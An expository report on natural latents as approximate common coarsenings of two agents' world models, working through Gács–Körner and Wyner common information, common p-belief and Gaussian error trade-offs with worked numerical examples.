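# Natural latents as approximate common coarsenings of two agents' world models

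## Two models of one world, and what it means to share a variable

A natural latent is a variable that each of several parts of the world nearly determines, and that accounts for nearly all the statistical dependence between those parts. The usual example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any fair-sized portion of the gas is enough to measure it, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one portion gives almost no information about a portion some distance away. Two people, or a person and a machine, can predict the same observations equally well and still describe what lies behind them in different terms. *Natural Latents* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2025) uses these variables to address the old problem of when one of them can be sure that a variable in their own description is also present, perhaps in another form, in the other's.

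Wentworth and Lorell take the difficulty from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who popularized the point that theories with radically different internal structures can make exactly the same testable predictions. In practice, concepts do seem to match a good deal. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have largely worked out the possible meanings before they heard it, and researchers find what look like representations of human concepts in trained neural networks. This is decent evidence that agreement is common, but Wentworth and Lorell want a guarantee that a particular concept in one model has a counterpart in another, which this evidence does not provide.

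The guarantee matters for values because, as *The Pointers Problem* argues, a person cares about things in their own model, such as trees or the happiness of strangers, and not about the light that reaches their eyes. A machine acting for that person must find those things in its own model, which may contain nothing that corresponds to them.

### The two-agent setting

The two agents, Alice and Bob, are Bayesian, which means each assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be and revises them by the rules of probability as data come in. Each has a generative model, which describes how hidden causes produce the data and determines the probability of any observation. A latent, written Λ, is a variable in an agent's model that the agent does not observe. An agent's ontology is the set of latents its model uses to describe the world.

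Whether a variable is latent depends on the observer. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the example of Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Neptune was latent for all of them until September 1846, when Johann Galle saw it through a telescope. Even agents with the same data can differ in how well they infer what they don't observe. In another example, a drone streams its camera and laser-ranging feeds to a human operator, who cannot interpret the laser points, so the AI can make much better guesses about the shape and distance of objects. Friedl, Ward and colleagues study how to get an AI to report honestly what it believes about variables that are latent for the people asking, so they give every variable in the environment a unique name that a question can refer to.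 Alice and Bob have no common list of names. Each has only a private set of latents, and the question is whether any of Alice's matches any of Bob's.

The setting has three assumptions. First, Alice and Bob assign the same probability distribution to some set of observed variables, though they may disagree about other observations. Second, they agree on how to divide that set into parts X1, X2 and so on, called views here. The views can be pictured as separated in space or time, but the mathematics does not require this. Third, each agent's latents must explain all the dependence between the views, so that once the latents are known, one view gives no further help in predicting another. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation.

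A small example shows how much two models can differ under all three assumptions. A valley has two daily logs. The north log, X1, records whether the trees are in leaf and whether it rained. The south log, X2, records whether the pond is frozen and whether the wind blew. There are only two seasons, summer and winter, and they are equally likely. The trees are in leaf exactly when it is summer, and the pond is frozen exactly when it is winter. Rain in the north and wind in the south each occur on half of all days, independently of the season and of each other.

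Alice explains the logs by the season and the type of cloud. In her model, layered cloud brings rain in the north, heaped cloud does not, and the southern wind is due to chance. Bob explains the logs by the season and the pressure band. In his model, low pressure brings the wind, high pressure does not, and the northern rain is due to chance. Both models give each of the eight possible pairs of log entries a probability of 1/8, so no amount of data will favour one over the other. Both also satisfy mediation. The logs have the season in common, and each agent has a latent for it.

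Anyone who reads both logs learns the season and cloud type from Alice's record for the day, and the season and pressure band from Bob's. The table gives the probability of each combination (own arithmetic).

| Alice's record | summer, low pressure | summer, high pressure | winter, low pressure | winter, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| summer, layered cloud | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| summer, heaped cloud | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
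| winter, layered cloud | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| winter, heaped cloud | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Neither record is a function of the other. If Alice reports a summer day with layered cloud, Bob could report either pressure band, and if Bob reports a summer day with low pressure, Alice could report either cloud type. So neither agent can compute the other's full description of the day from their own, but both can compute the season, which is a function of each record alone.

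A variable that is a function of another is a coarsening of it, because it merges some of the other's values. Season is a coarsening of Alice's record because it merges "summer, layered" with "summer, heaped", and does the same for winter. It is also a coarsening of Bob's record, so it is a common coarsening of the two. A constant is a common coarsening of any set of variables, but it is useless because it merges all their values. The important question is therefore how much information a common coarsening retains.

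### Measuring what one variable leaves open

Most of the theory concerns variables that are almost functions of one another. Whether one variable is a function of another is a yes-or-no question, so we use information theory to measure how close they come. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017) introduces the four basic quantities, starting from KL divergence and deriving the rest. The numbers below for the valley are this report's own calculations.

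Entropy, H(A), is the average uncertainty about a variable A. It equals −Σ p(a) log p(a), summed over the values a that A can take, and its unit is the bit when the logarithms are base 2. Alice's record has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify its value.

Conditional entropy, H(A|B), is the average uncertainty left about A once B is known. It equals the entropy of the pair minus the entropy of B. The two records together have eight equally likely combinations, or 3 bits of entropy, and Bob's record alone has 2 bits, so someone who knows Bob's record has 1 bit of uncertainty left about Alice's, which is the cloud type. The season has a conditional entropy of 0 given Bob's record. In general, H(A|B) is 0 exactly when A is a function of B. Wentworth and Lorell therefore count A as approximately a function of B when H(A|B)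 is at most some small number of bits.

Mutual information, I(A;B), is how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A, or H(A) − H(A|B). For the two records it is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, and it is the same in either direction. Chodrow also proves that processing a variable cannot increase its information about another, so a coarsening can at best preserve that information. If Alice discards the cloud type and keeps the season, she still has the whole 1 bit her record held about Bob's, while the cloud type alone would give her none.

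KL divergence measures how much evidence, on average, each observation drawn from a distribution p gives against another distribution q over the same outcomes. Its formula is Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)). In Chodrow's example, a player believes that the four suits in an endless deck are equally common, but someone has removed the black cards. Each draw then gives an average of 1 bit of evidence against the player's belief (0.69 in the natural-logarithm units Chodrow uses). Under that belief, the probability of drawing no black cards in 100 draws is around 10⁻³⁰. Alice and Bob agree about the logs in the sense that the KL divergence between their predictions is zero.

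Divergence can also measure how well latents mediate. Suppose a forecaster knows how often each entry occurs in each log but treats the logs as independent. The forecaster spreads probability evenly over sixteen combinations of entries, when only eight ever occur, and so loses 1 bit a day. This loss equals the mutual information between the logs, because mutual information is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and the one that would hold if the variables were independent. The same loss, computed with an agent's latents held fixed, is the number of bits of dependence between the logs left over after accounting for those latents. It is zero for Alice's latents and for Bob's.

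The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. It is 1 bit a day from the valley's distribution to that of the forecaster who treats the logs as unrelated. It is infinite in the other direction, because if the logs were unrelated, leaves and ice would eventually appear on the same day, which Alice and Bob both hold to be impossible.

### Views and agents

The season has two roles here that are easy to confuse. It is a function of each view, because the north log determines it through the leaves and the south log determines it through the ice. It is also a function of each agent's latents, because Alice and Bob both have it in their records. A view is a piece of the observed world, which Alice and Bob divide up in the same way. An agent holds a model, and the latents in that model may be anything that helps explain the observations.

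Two agents can share a variable even when one of the logs gives no information about it. Suppose a third agent, Erin, keeps season, cloud type and pressure band. Cloud type is then a function of Alice's latents and also of Erin's, so they share it, and Alice can talk to Erin about clouds without loss. Yet the south log gives no information about cloud type. The fact that Alice and Erin share it gives Alice no reason to expect that another agent will have a latent for clouds; Bob, for example, has none.

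In the opposite case, Frank has cloud type as his only latent, and his model includes a brute rule that leaves and ice never occur together. He predicts the logs as well as anyone. Season is still a function of each view, but not of Frank's latents, because knowing the cloud type still leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the season. His model fails the mediation condition because the two logs still share 1 bit when the cloud type is held fixed. His rule accounts for that bit, but he has no latent that explains it.

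Frank's failure connects the question about views to the question about agents, because it shows that an agent's latents cannot explain all the dependence between the views if they leave out something that every view fixes. Suppose Bob's latents did not determine the season on some day. Given everything in his record, leaves and ice would each be uncertain, but it would be certain that exactly one of them was present. The logs would then still depend on each other, so his latents would not have explained all the dependence. Any agent who agrees with Alice about the logs and satisfies mediation must therefore have the season somewhere in their latents, however they encode it.

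The natural-latents proposal is to use the question about views to answer the question about agents. Wentworth and Lorell frame it as a guarantee that Alice wants before she knows anything about Bob's latents, since a variable she happens to share with one agent is of little use when the next may think differently. She can check whether each view fixes her variable without going through every model Bob might hold, because the check depends only on her own model and on predictions they already share.

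The check holds exactly in the valley because the leaves and the ice always indicate the same season. Real logs are less consistent. If the pond indicates the wrong season on one day in a hundred, taking the leaves as the standard, the uncertainty about the season given the south log is about 0.08 bits (own arithmetic). That hardly matters for planning a week, but the only exact common coarsening of the two logs is then a constant.

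## Exact common coarsenings and why noise destroys them

An error on one day in a hundred destroys the valley's exact common coarsening, because exactness depends only on which values can occur together, not on how often they do.

### Finding the common part

Two views X1 and X2 with finitely many values can be drawn as a graph, with a dot on the left for each value of X1, a dot on the right for each value of X2, and a line between two dots whenever that pair of values has positive probability. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) traces this graph to a 1973 paper by Péter Gács and János Körner. The graph splits into connected components, which are groups of dots with a path of lines between any two members and no line to a dot outside. The common part of the views is the label of the component containing the observed pair.

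No common coarsening can contain more than the common part, which is the component label. Suppose a variable equals both f(X1) and g(X2). If x can occur with y and also with y′, then g(y) and g(y′) both equal f(x), so they equal each other. Repeating this step along the lines shows that the variable has the same value throughout a component. The component label is itself a function of each view, because every dot lies in exactly one component. So the label is a common coarsening of the views, and every other common coarsening is a coarsening of it. Its entropy is the Gács–Körner common information.

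In the valley, lines connect both leafy entries in the north log to both ice-free entries in the south log, and both bare entries to both frozen ones. No line joins the two groups, so there are two components, and the label is the season.

dit's *Gács-Körner Common Information*, a documentation page for an information-theory software library, presents the construction as a game. Each of two players sees one view, and they cannot talk. In every round they must write down the same symbol, and they want that symbol to have as much entropy as possible. In the worked example both views take values from 0 to 3. The values 2 and 3 always match across the views, but 0 and 1 occur in all four combinations. A player who sees 0 cannot tell whether the other sees 0 or 1, so the players must write the same symbol for both values. They end up with three symbols, of probability 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which is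 1.5 bits. (These players each see one view, unlike Alice and Bob, who both model all the views.)

Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, give an example that is closer to a mismatch of concepts. Two perception systems from different manufacturers watch the same road junction, and each labels passing objects with its own set of labels. The first has the label "car" where the second has "sedan" and "SUV". The finest labelling that both systems can compute and always agree on is light vehicle, heavy vehicle and person. But if the first system ever gives an SUV one of its heavy-vehicle labels, this links light vehicles to heavy ones and the two classes merge.

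Two views can also share a cause without sharing a common part. In another of Karakasis and Saad's examples, A, B and C are independent fair bits. One view is 1 exactly when A and B are both 1, and the other is 1 exactly when A and C are both 1. The views are dependent only because both use A, and they have about 0.07 bits of mutual information (own arithmetic). But all four pairs of values can occur, so the graph is connected and the common part is a constant.

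The entropy of the common part is at most the mutual information between the views. The two are equal exactly when the views are independent given the common part, in which case the common part is also a mediator. An exact natural latent therefore requires the graph to have separate components and the views to be independent within each component.

### A one-bit common part and 1% noise

Suppose X1 and X2 each take the values 1 to 4. Their joint distribution is uniform over two blocks of a four-by-four table, one where both values are 1 or 2 and one where both are 3 or 4, so each of the eight cells in the blocks has probability 1/8. The graph has two components, so the common part is the block label, which has 1 bit of entropy. Within a block the views are independent, so the mutual information is also 1 bit and the block label is an exact natural latent.

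Mixing in 1% of the uniform distribution over all sixteen cells lowers the probability of each cell in the blocks slightly, to 0.124375, and raises that of each other cell from 0 to 0.000625. Every value of X1 can now occur with every value of X2, so the graph is connected and the common part drops from 1 bit to 0.

The noise lowers the mutual information only slightly, from 1 bit to 0.955 bits. Each view still has 2 bits of entropy, and the only new uncertainty about the pair is whether both views point to the same block. They point to different blocks once in 200 observations, so this uncertainty has an entropy of 0.045 bits, which is the amount of mutual information lost. The table shows the results for other amounts of noise (own arithmetic).

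| Uniform distribution mixed in | Views point to different blocks | Common part | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | never | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.01% | 1 in 20,000 | 0 bits | 0.999 bits |
| 1% | 1 in 200 | 0 bits | 0.955 bits |
| 10% | 1 in 20 | 0 bits | 0.714 bits |

Because of this jump, nobody can establish from data alone that a common part exists. With 0.01% noise, 10,000 observations have about a 61% chance of containing no mismatch (own arithmetic), and an agent who saw no mismatch could not tell whether the true common part was 1 bit or nothing. A cautious Bayesian would also hesitate to give any cell a probability of exactly zero, because no later observation could raise it.

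### Longer runs of observations do not help

Gács and Körner's theorem implies that the players cannot recover the lost bit by watching for longer. Repetition does overcome noise in communication, where a sender can encode a message so that the receiver almost never gets it wrong. Here, suppose that each player sees n independent observations of their own view, and they look for a variable Z that each run nearly determines. This means that the uncertainty about Z given either run is less than nε bits, where they can make ε as small as they like by taking n large enough. Z can then hold at most as many bits per observation as the entropy of the common part of a single observation, which is zero if the graph is connected.

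Csiszar (2023), in *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*, gives a short argument for the connected case. If the players could extract information at some positive rate, then a limiting step would yield a variable Z for a single observation that explained some of the dependence between the views. Z may contain random noise, so it need not be a function of the views. Given X1, learning X2 would add nothing about Z, and given X2, learning X1 would add nothing. In the table of pairs, with X1 along one side and X2 along the other, Z must therefore have the same distribution in all possible cells that share a row or a column. When the graph is connected, moves along rows and columns link every possible cell to every other, so the distribution of Z is the same everywhere. Z is then independent of both views and explains none of the dependence, which is a contradiction.

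The theorem still allows the players in the noisy table to write down something useful. If they each record the block label for n observations, each record holds n bits of information, and each player has 0.045n bits of uncertainty about the other's record. But they cannot push the uncertainty per observation to zero and still keep some information per observation. A sender can do the equivalent because the sender chooses the signal, whereas here chance produces both runs of observations.

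Hans Witsenhausen strengthened the result in 1975. *On the Duality of Additivity and Tensorization* (2015) summarizes his result as showing that players whose views have no common part cannot extract even one common random bit, however long their runs. His proof uses the maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation between any function of X1 and any function of X2. If the views have a common part with more than one value, the maximal correlation is 1, because both players can compute the same number. Witsenhausen showed that the converse also holds under mild conditions, which are always met when at least one view has finitely many values.

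The maximal correlation does not rise with repeated independent observations, and *On Non-Interactive Simulation of Joint Distributions* (2015) gives a short proof. The proof divides each cell's probability P(x,y) by √(P(x)P(y)) and treats the result as a matrix. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions. For this matrix, the largest is always 1 and the second largest is the maximal correlation. For two independent observations, each singular value is the product of one singular value from each observation's matrix. None of these exceeds 1, so the second largest product is 1 times the second largest value for a single observation.

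For the table with 1% noise, the maximal correlation is 0.99, and the players reach it by scoring the blocks +1 and −1. This limits how often they can agree (own arithmetic). If each player computes a fair bit from a run of any length, the correlation between the bits is the probability that they match minus the probability that they differ. This correlation cannot exceed 0.99, so the bits match at most 99.5% of the time. The block label from a single observation already reaches this limit. Taking a majority vote over many observations is worse because the votes are often close, so the players' majorities differ in about 4.5% of long runs.

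### Why most distributions have no common part

The four-by-four table had eight empty cells before the noise. Splitting any four-by-four table into two components requires at least six cells with a probability of exactly zero (own arithmetic). A distribution picked at random from all those on the table has, with probability 1, no empty cells, so its graph is connected. A generic distribution therefore has no common part, and where an exceptional distribution does have one, an arbitrarily small change to the distribution can remove it.

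Noise also destroys exact common coarsenings of continuous measurements. Suppose that two thermometers measure the temperature of a gas, and that their readings have a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation ρ. Karakasis and Saad report that the maximal correlation is then |ρ|, so no transformation of the readings can make them correlate more strongly. Unless one reading is an exact linear function of the other, |ρ| is below 1 and the readings have no exact common coarsening. This holds even when they share a lot of information. Their mutual information is −½ log(1−ρ²), which is about 2.8 bits at a correlation of 0.99 (own arithmetic) and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The temperature of a gas, the standard example of a natural latent, therefore fails the exact test when the thermometers have ordinary errors.

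The exceptions are cases where both views contain an exact copy of something. For example, two computer logs with the same date stamp have the date as a common part, as long as it is never miscopied. In *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, Yu and Tan (2022) describe the common information as zero for most non-pathological sources, and conclude that on its own it does not measure how similar two sources are. Aaron Wyner's common information, defined in 1975, requires only that the shared variable mediate between the views, not that each view determine it.

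### Common knowledge and common p-belief

Robert Aumann's 1976 work in the theory of knowledge uses the same construction, and Banerjee and Griffith (2015) present it alongside Gács and Körner's in *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information*. Each player partitions the possible states of the world into cells and knows only which cell contains the true state. The meet of two partitions is the finest partition that is coarser than both. An event is common knowledge if it contains the meet's cell that holds the true state. Both players then know that the event has occurred, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

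In Banerjee and Griffith's example there are four states. The first player cannot tell state 1 from state 4, the second cannot tell state 1 from state 2, and each can make every other distinction. The true state is 2, so both players know that the state is 1 or 2. But the second player cannot rule out state 1, and in state 1 the first player would think that the state might be 4. The event "1 or 2" is therefore not common knowledge. The meet has only two cells, {1, 2, 4} and {3}.

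If the states are the pairs of values with positive probability, the cells of the meet are the components of the graph. Each line that joins two components represents a possibility that some player cannot rule out. With 1% noise in the table, a player who sees a 1 cannot rule out that the other sees a 3, so the block is no longer common knowledge, even when both players are almost certain of it.

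Dov Monderer and Dov Samet dealt with this fragility in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (1989). They replaced knowledge with p-belief. A player p-believes an event if its probability, given what the player has seen, is at least p. An event is evident p-belief if every player p-believes it whenever it occurs. An event E is common p-belief at a state if some evident p-belief event contains that state and every player p-believes E whenever that evident event occurs. Common p-belief keeps the infinitely many levels of common knowledge but allows some doubt at each level.

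In the noisy table, whenever both values are 1 or 2, each player gives that event a probability of 0.995, so the event is common 0.995-belief (own arithmetic). As the noise shrinks, p rises smoothly towards 1, unlike the common part, which jumps. Aumann had proved that if players start with the same probabilities and their revised probabilities for an event are common knowledge, the revised probabilities are equal. Monderer and Samet showed that if the revised probabilities are only common p-belief, they differ by at most 2(1−p), which is 0.01 here.

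Bounding an entropy also relaxes the exact definition. Karakasis and Saad describe a version from data compression research. In it, Salamatian and colleagues accept any function f of the first view for which H(f(X1)|X2) is at most a chosen δ. With δ set at 0.05 bits, the block label qualifies again despite the noise.

Unlike common p-belief, an entropy bound is an average over all states. Suppose the valley's original logs have no errors, except that the south log is blank on one random day in a thousand. The uncertainty about the season given the south log is then only 0.001 bits. But on a blank day the log's reader gives each season a probability of one half, so the season is not common p-belief that day for any p above one half. A high p does not guarantee a small entropy either. If a variable has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values and a player gives the right one a probability of 0.995, the remaining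 0.5% may be spread so widely that about 5 bits of uncertainty remain (own arithmetic).

Common p-belief also applies to individual events, which need not together define a variable. In the noisy table, "both values are 1 or 2" and "both values are 3 or 4" are each common 0.995-belief when they occur, but in one observation out of 200 neither occurs. An entropy bound applies to a variable that has a value at every state, as a latent in an agent's model does. Neither relaxation requires the shared event or variable to explain the dependence between the views, so neither guarantees mediation.

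## The relaxed definition: nearly determined by each view

Wentworth and Lorell supply the missing condition by pairing the entropy bound with a bound on mediation. For two views, a latent Λ is a natural latent to within ε bits when it meets both of these conditions:

- Redundancy: H(Λ|Xi) ≤ ε for every view Xi. Someone who sees only one view has at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ.
- Mediation: I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ ε. Among cases where Λ has the same value, the views share at most ε bits on average.

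Like the mediation error, the redundancy error is a KL divergence. It compares a distribution in which a second copy of Λ always matches the original with one in which the copy is drawn using only what the view reveals. This divergence equals H(Λ|Xi). Because both errors are measured in bits, proofs can add them.

Each condition is easy to meet alone. A constant has no redundancy error, but it leaves all the mutual information between the views unexplained. A copy of X1 mediates perfectly, because X2 adds nothing about X1 once X1 is known, but it also includes everything private to X1. In the valley, a copy of the north log includes the rain, so a reader of the south log has a full bit of uncertainty about it.

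The same three errors, two for redundancy and one for mediation, appeared earlier in cryptography. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012), in *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling*, studied which combinations of values these errors can take for a given pair of views. Any two can always be zero. A constant latent makes both redundancy errors zero, and a copy of either view makes the mediation error and one redundancy error zero. All three can be zero only if the views have an exact natural latent.

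Their redundancy error, I(Λ;X2|X1), is slightly weaker than Wentworth and Lorell's. It measures how much information the second view adds about Λ once the first is known. It is never more than H(Λ|X1), and the two are equal when both views together determine Λ. The weaker form suits stochastic natural latents, which may contain noise that no view reveals. A lower bound on the weaker error is also a lower bound on the stricter one, which matters for the bounds derived below.

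The weaker error also has a practical meaning in the game where two players each see one view and must write down the same symbols. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran add a helper who sees both views and can send each player a separate message. If the helper sends each player as many bits per observation as that player's redundancy error, then over a long run the players can agree on a record with as much information about the views as Λ has. When the message rate falls to zero bits per observation, the players can again agree only on the common part.

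A bound in bits also limits how often a guess from one view can be wrong. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an online post on the conditional-entropy version of the theory, leaves open whether a low H(Λ|Xi) means that some function of the view equals Λ with high probability. It does mean this (own arithmetic), because if a variable has h bits of entropy, its most likely value has probability at least 2⁻ʰ. Guessing the most likely value of Λ given the view is therefore right with probability at least 2^(−ε), averaged over the values of the view, which is 97% for an error of 0.045 bits.

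### Temperature as a natural latent

In the gas example, the views are the detailed molecular states of separate portions of the gas. Temperature meets both conditions only approximately. It is approximately redundant because estimates from different portions almost always nearly agree. It approximately mediates because chaotic molecular motion removes most of the remaining dependence between portions that are not too close together.

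Each view must be large enough to nearly determine the latent. A single molecule would be too small, because its speed is a poor guide to the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about 1,000 rolls of a die with an unknown bias. If each roll is a view, no view comes close to determining the bias. But if the first 500 rolls are one view and the last 500 are the other, each gives a good estimate, and the two views are independent given the bias.

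No finite set of measurements determines every digit of a real number, so H(Λ|Xi) is infinite for the exact bias or temperature, and neither meets the redundancy condition. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* therefore claims only that each batch of rolls determines the bias "to reasonable precision". Rounding makes the latent easier to determine from one view, but it raises the mediation error by discarding detail that both views reflect.

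### The noisy table under the relaxed definition

In the four-by-four table with 1% noise, the common part is a constant even though the views share 0.955 bits. Let Λ be the block label read from X1, which is 0 if X1 is 1 or 2, and 1 if it is 3 or 4. Its errors are as follows (own arithmetic):

- X1 determines Λ, so the first redundancy error is 0.
- The block of X2 differs from Λ once in 200 observations, so the second redundancy error is 0.045 bits.
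- Given Λ, the two values of X1 in that block are equally likely and predict the same distribution for X2, so the mediation error is 0.

The block label is therefore a natural latent to within 0.045 bits. In the game with a helper, the players can agree on a full bit per observation if the helper sends 0.045 bits per observation to the player who sees X2 and nothing to the other player, compared with zero bits per observation without a helper.

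A latent that underlies both views does slightly better (own arithmetic). Suppose a fair bit selects the block, and each view independently lands in the wrong block about once in 400 observations. This reproduces the noisy table exactly and makes the hidden bit an exact mediator. Each view leaves the same 0.025 bits of uncertainty about the hidden bit, so the larger redundancy error falls from 0.045 to 0.025 bits. The hidden bit is not a function of the two views, because it can't be determined when the views fall in different blocks.

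Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran use a table of this kind as their first example, and they prove that the errors change smoothly with the distribution whenever the views have finitely many values. Suppose noise moves a fraction t of the probability from some cells to others. Any combination of errors that was possible before the change is still possible afterwards if each error may grow by 2h(t) + t log m bits, where h(t) is the entropy of an event with probability t and m is the number of values of whichever view can take more. For the table with 1% noise, t is 0.005 and m is 4, so the theorem guarantees a latent whose errors are all at most 0.10 bits (own arithmetic). The block label has smaller errors, but the theorem covers every finite table with a little noise added, even if nobody has found a good latent for it by hand. The guarantee weakens as m grows and doesn't apply to continuous views.

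### Wyner's common information

The common part is the most informative variable with no redundancy error. Wyner's common information, C, is instead the size of the smallest variable with no mediation error. It is the minimum of I(X1,X2;Λ), the information that the latent carries about the pair of views, over all latents Λ conditional on which the views are independent. Suppose two machines must produce a long run of matched observations, one producing X1 and the other X2. C is the number of shared random bits they need per observation, and each machine can generate the rest of its randomness separately.

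The following identity connects C with the errors of a natural latent:

I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

The left side is the total redundancy error in the weaker form. The right side is the information that the latent has about the views, minus the information they share, plus the mediation error. A rearranged version appears in Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran's work, and it holds for every latent and every pair of views. To derive it, note first that the latent's information about both views is its information about X1 plus whatever X2 adds, so I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(Λ;X1). Next, expand the information that X1 has about the pair (Λ, X2) in two orders:

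I(X1;X2) + I(Λ;X1|X2) = I(Λ;X1) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

Adding the two equations cancels I(Λ;X1) and leaves the identity. For the block label in the noisy table, the left side is 0 + 0.045 and the right side is 1 − 0.955 + 0.

If Λ mediates exactly, the last term is zero. Redundancy errors cannot be negative, so Λ must then contain at least as much information about the views as the views share with each other. C is therefore at least the mutual information I. The Gács–Körner common information K, the entropy of the common part, is at most I, so K ≤ I ≤ C for any pair of views.

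An exact natural latent exists only when K, I and C are equal. Such a latent has no errors, so by the identity it has exactly I bits about the views. It mediates exactly, so C is at most I. It is also a function of each view, which makes it a common coarsening with I bits of entropy, so K is at least I. Conversely, if K equals I, the common part mediates and is itself an exact natural latent. In the clean table, all three are 1 bit. With 1% noise, K is 0, I is 0.955 and C is 0.995 bits (own arithmetic, using Wyner's formula for two noisy copies of a bit).

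When no exact natural latent exists, the two gaps in the ordering also measure how much error is unavoidable if one condition must hold exactly. If the redundancy errors must be zero, the smallest possible mediation error is I − K. If the mediation error must be zero, the smallest possible total redundancy error is C − I, which *Tension Bounds for Information Complexity* (2014) calls the Wyner tension. In the noisy table, I − K is nearly a full bit while C − I is only 0.04 bits, so requiring perfect redundancy forces a much larger error than requiring perfect mediation.

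### Two thermometers with correlation 0.9

Suppose the two thermometers' jointly Gaussian readings have a correlation of 0.9. The readings have no common part, so K = 0, and their mutual information is about 1.20 bits. For a positive correlation ρ, Wyner's common information is C = ½ log((1+ρ)/(1−ρ)), which is about 2.12 bits here. The smallest full explanation of the dependence therefore has almost twice as much information about the readings as they share with each other.

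The latent that achieves this minimum is what a physicist would probably write down first. It is a Gaussian temperature Λ to which each thermometer adds its own independent error:

Xi = √ρ Λ + √(1−ρ) Ni

The total redundancy error is C − I = log(1+ρ), or 0.93 bits, split equally between the views by symmetry. Each view's share can also be found from how well each thermometer measures the temperature (own arithmetic). Before any reading, Λ has a variance of 1. One reading reduces this to 1 − ρ, and the second divides that by 1 + ρ. Dividing a variance by some factor adds half the logarithm of that factor in information, so the second reading adds ½ log 1.9, or 0.46 bits.

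This error grows as the thermometers improve. It approaches half a bit per view as ρ approaches 1, because the second reading then nearly halves the remaining variance. But at ρ = 1 the readings are identical, so either can serve as Λ and the error is zero. This is consistent with the smoothness theorem for finite tables, because the error the theorem allows grows with the number of values a view can take, and a reading on a continuous scale can take infinitely many.

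### Trading one error for the other

An agent can reduce the half-bit error by leaving some of the dependence unexplained. Wyner also proposed the quantity this requires, the smallest I(X1,X2;Λ) among latents with a mediation error of at most γ bits. Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, found its value for Gaussian views. Let α = √(1 − 2^(−2γ)), which is the correlation at which two Gaussian variables share exactly γ bits. For γ up to the mutual information, the minimum is:

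Cγ = ½ log [ (1+ρ)(1−α) / ((1−ρ)(1+α)) ]

Putting this into the identity gives the smallest possible total redundancy error, Cγ + γ − I. The terms (1−ρ) and (1−α) cancel, leaving log((1+ρ)/(1+α)). The larger of the two redundancy errors must be at least half of this:

r(γ) = ½ log((1+ρ)/(1+α))

A symmetric latent achieves this limit for both views at once. It is the temperature model, except that the thermometers' errors have a correlation of α and Λ has correspondingly less influence on the readings. Given Λ, the readings still have a correlation of α, so the mediation error is γ. The redundancy error is r(γ) bits, because one reading leaves Λ with a variance of (1−ρ)/(1−α) and adding the other divides that variance by (1+ρ)/(1+α) (own arithmetic).

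This construction shows only that the errors can be as low as the values in the formula. It is harder to prove that no other latent, Gaussian or not, does better. Mixing two exact mediators does not in general give another exact mediator, so the usual methods for convex problems do not apply. Sula and Gastpar give each bit of mediation error a weight μ and look for the latent with the lowest weighted total. They prove that a Gaussian latent always achieves this minimum, which gives a lower bound on Cγ for each μ. The bound is tightest at μ = 1/α, where it equals the formula above. The lower bound therefore matches the construction, so the trade-off curve is exact over all latents, not just Gaussian ones.

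The table shows the curve at a correlation of 0.9 (own arithmetic).

| Mediation error | Smallest redundancy error per view | Information the latent has about the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0.463 bits | 2.12 bits |
| 0.01 bits | 0.383 bits | 1.95 bits |
| 0.1 bits | 0.241 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 0.183 bits | 0.183 bits | 1.38 bits |
| 0.5 bits | 0.077 bits | 0.85 bits |
| 1.198 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

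The redundancy errors fall fastest with the first small departure from exact mediation. Leaving 0.01 bits unexplained, less than 1% of what the readings share, reduces each redundancy error by 17%. Leaving 0.1 bits unexplained nearly halves it. The curve is infinitely steep at zero mediation error, so eliminating the last fraction of a bit of mediation error raises the redundancy errors disproportionately. The last row is the constant, which explains none of what the readings share.

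An agent who wants all the errors to be small should choose α = ρ/(1+ρ), which makes them equal. Each error is then ½ log((1+ρ)²/(1+2ρ)) (own arithmetic). This is 0.183 bits at a correlation of 0.9, and it rises towards ½ log(4/3), about 0.21 bits, as the correlation approaches 1. At a given correlation, no latent over such readings can have all its errors below this equal-error value. Since the weaker redundancy error is never more than H(Λ|Xi), the same lower bound applies to Wentworth and Lorell's stricter definition, where the best achievable error may be higher.

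Sula and Gastpar also solve the case where the views share several Gaussian features. A change of coordinates separates the views into independent pairs, each with its own correlation. The best latent explains the strong pairs until the same correlation α remains in each, and it contains no information about pairs whose correlation is already below α. Suppose two weather stations' temperature readings have a correlation of 0.9, their humidity readings have a correlation of 0.3, and temperature and humidity are unrelated. Once the agent tolerates a total mediation error of 0.136 bits, the best latent contains no information about humidity (own arithmetic). As the tolerance grows, weakly shared features drop out of the latent one at a time.

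### Views that are not Gaussian

The identity holds for any distribution, so every pair of views has a trade-off curve of this kind. But according to *Common Information Components Analysis* (2020), Cγ has no known explicit formula for most distributions, and even for two noisy copies of a fair bit there is only a bound and a conjecture when γ is above zero.

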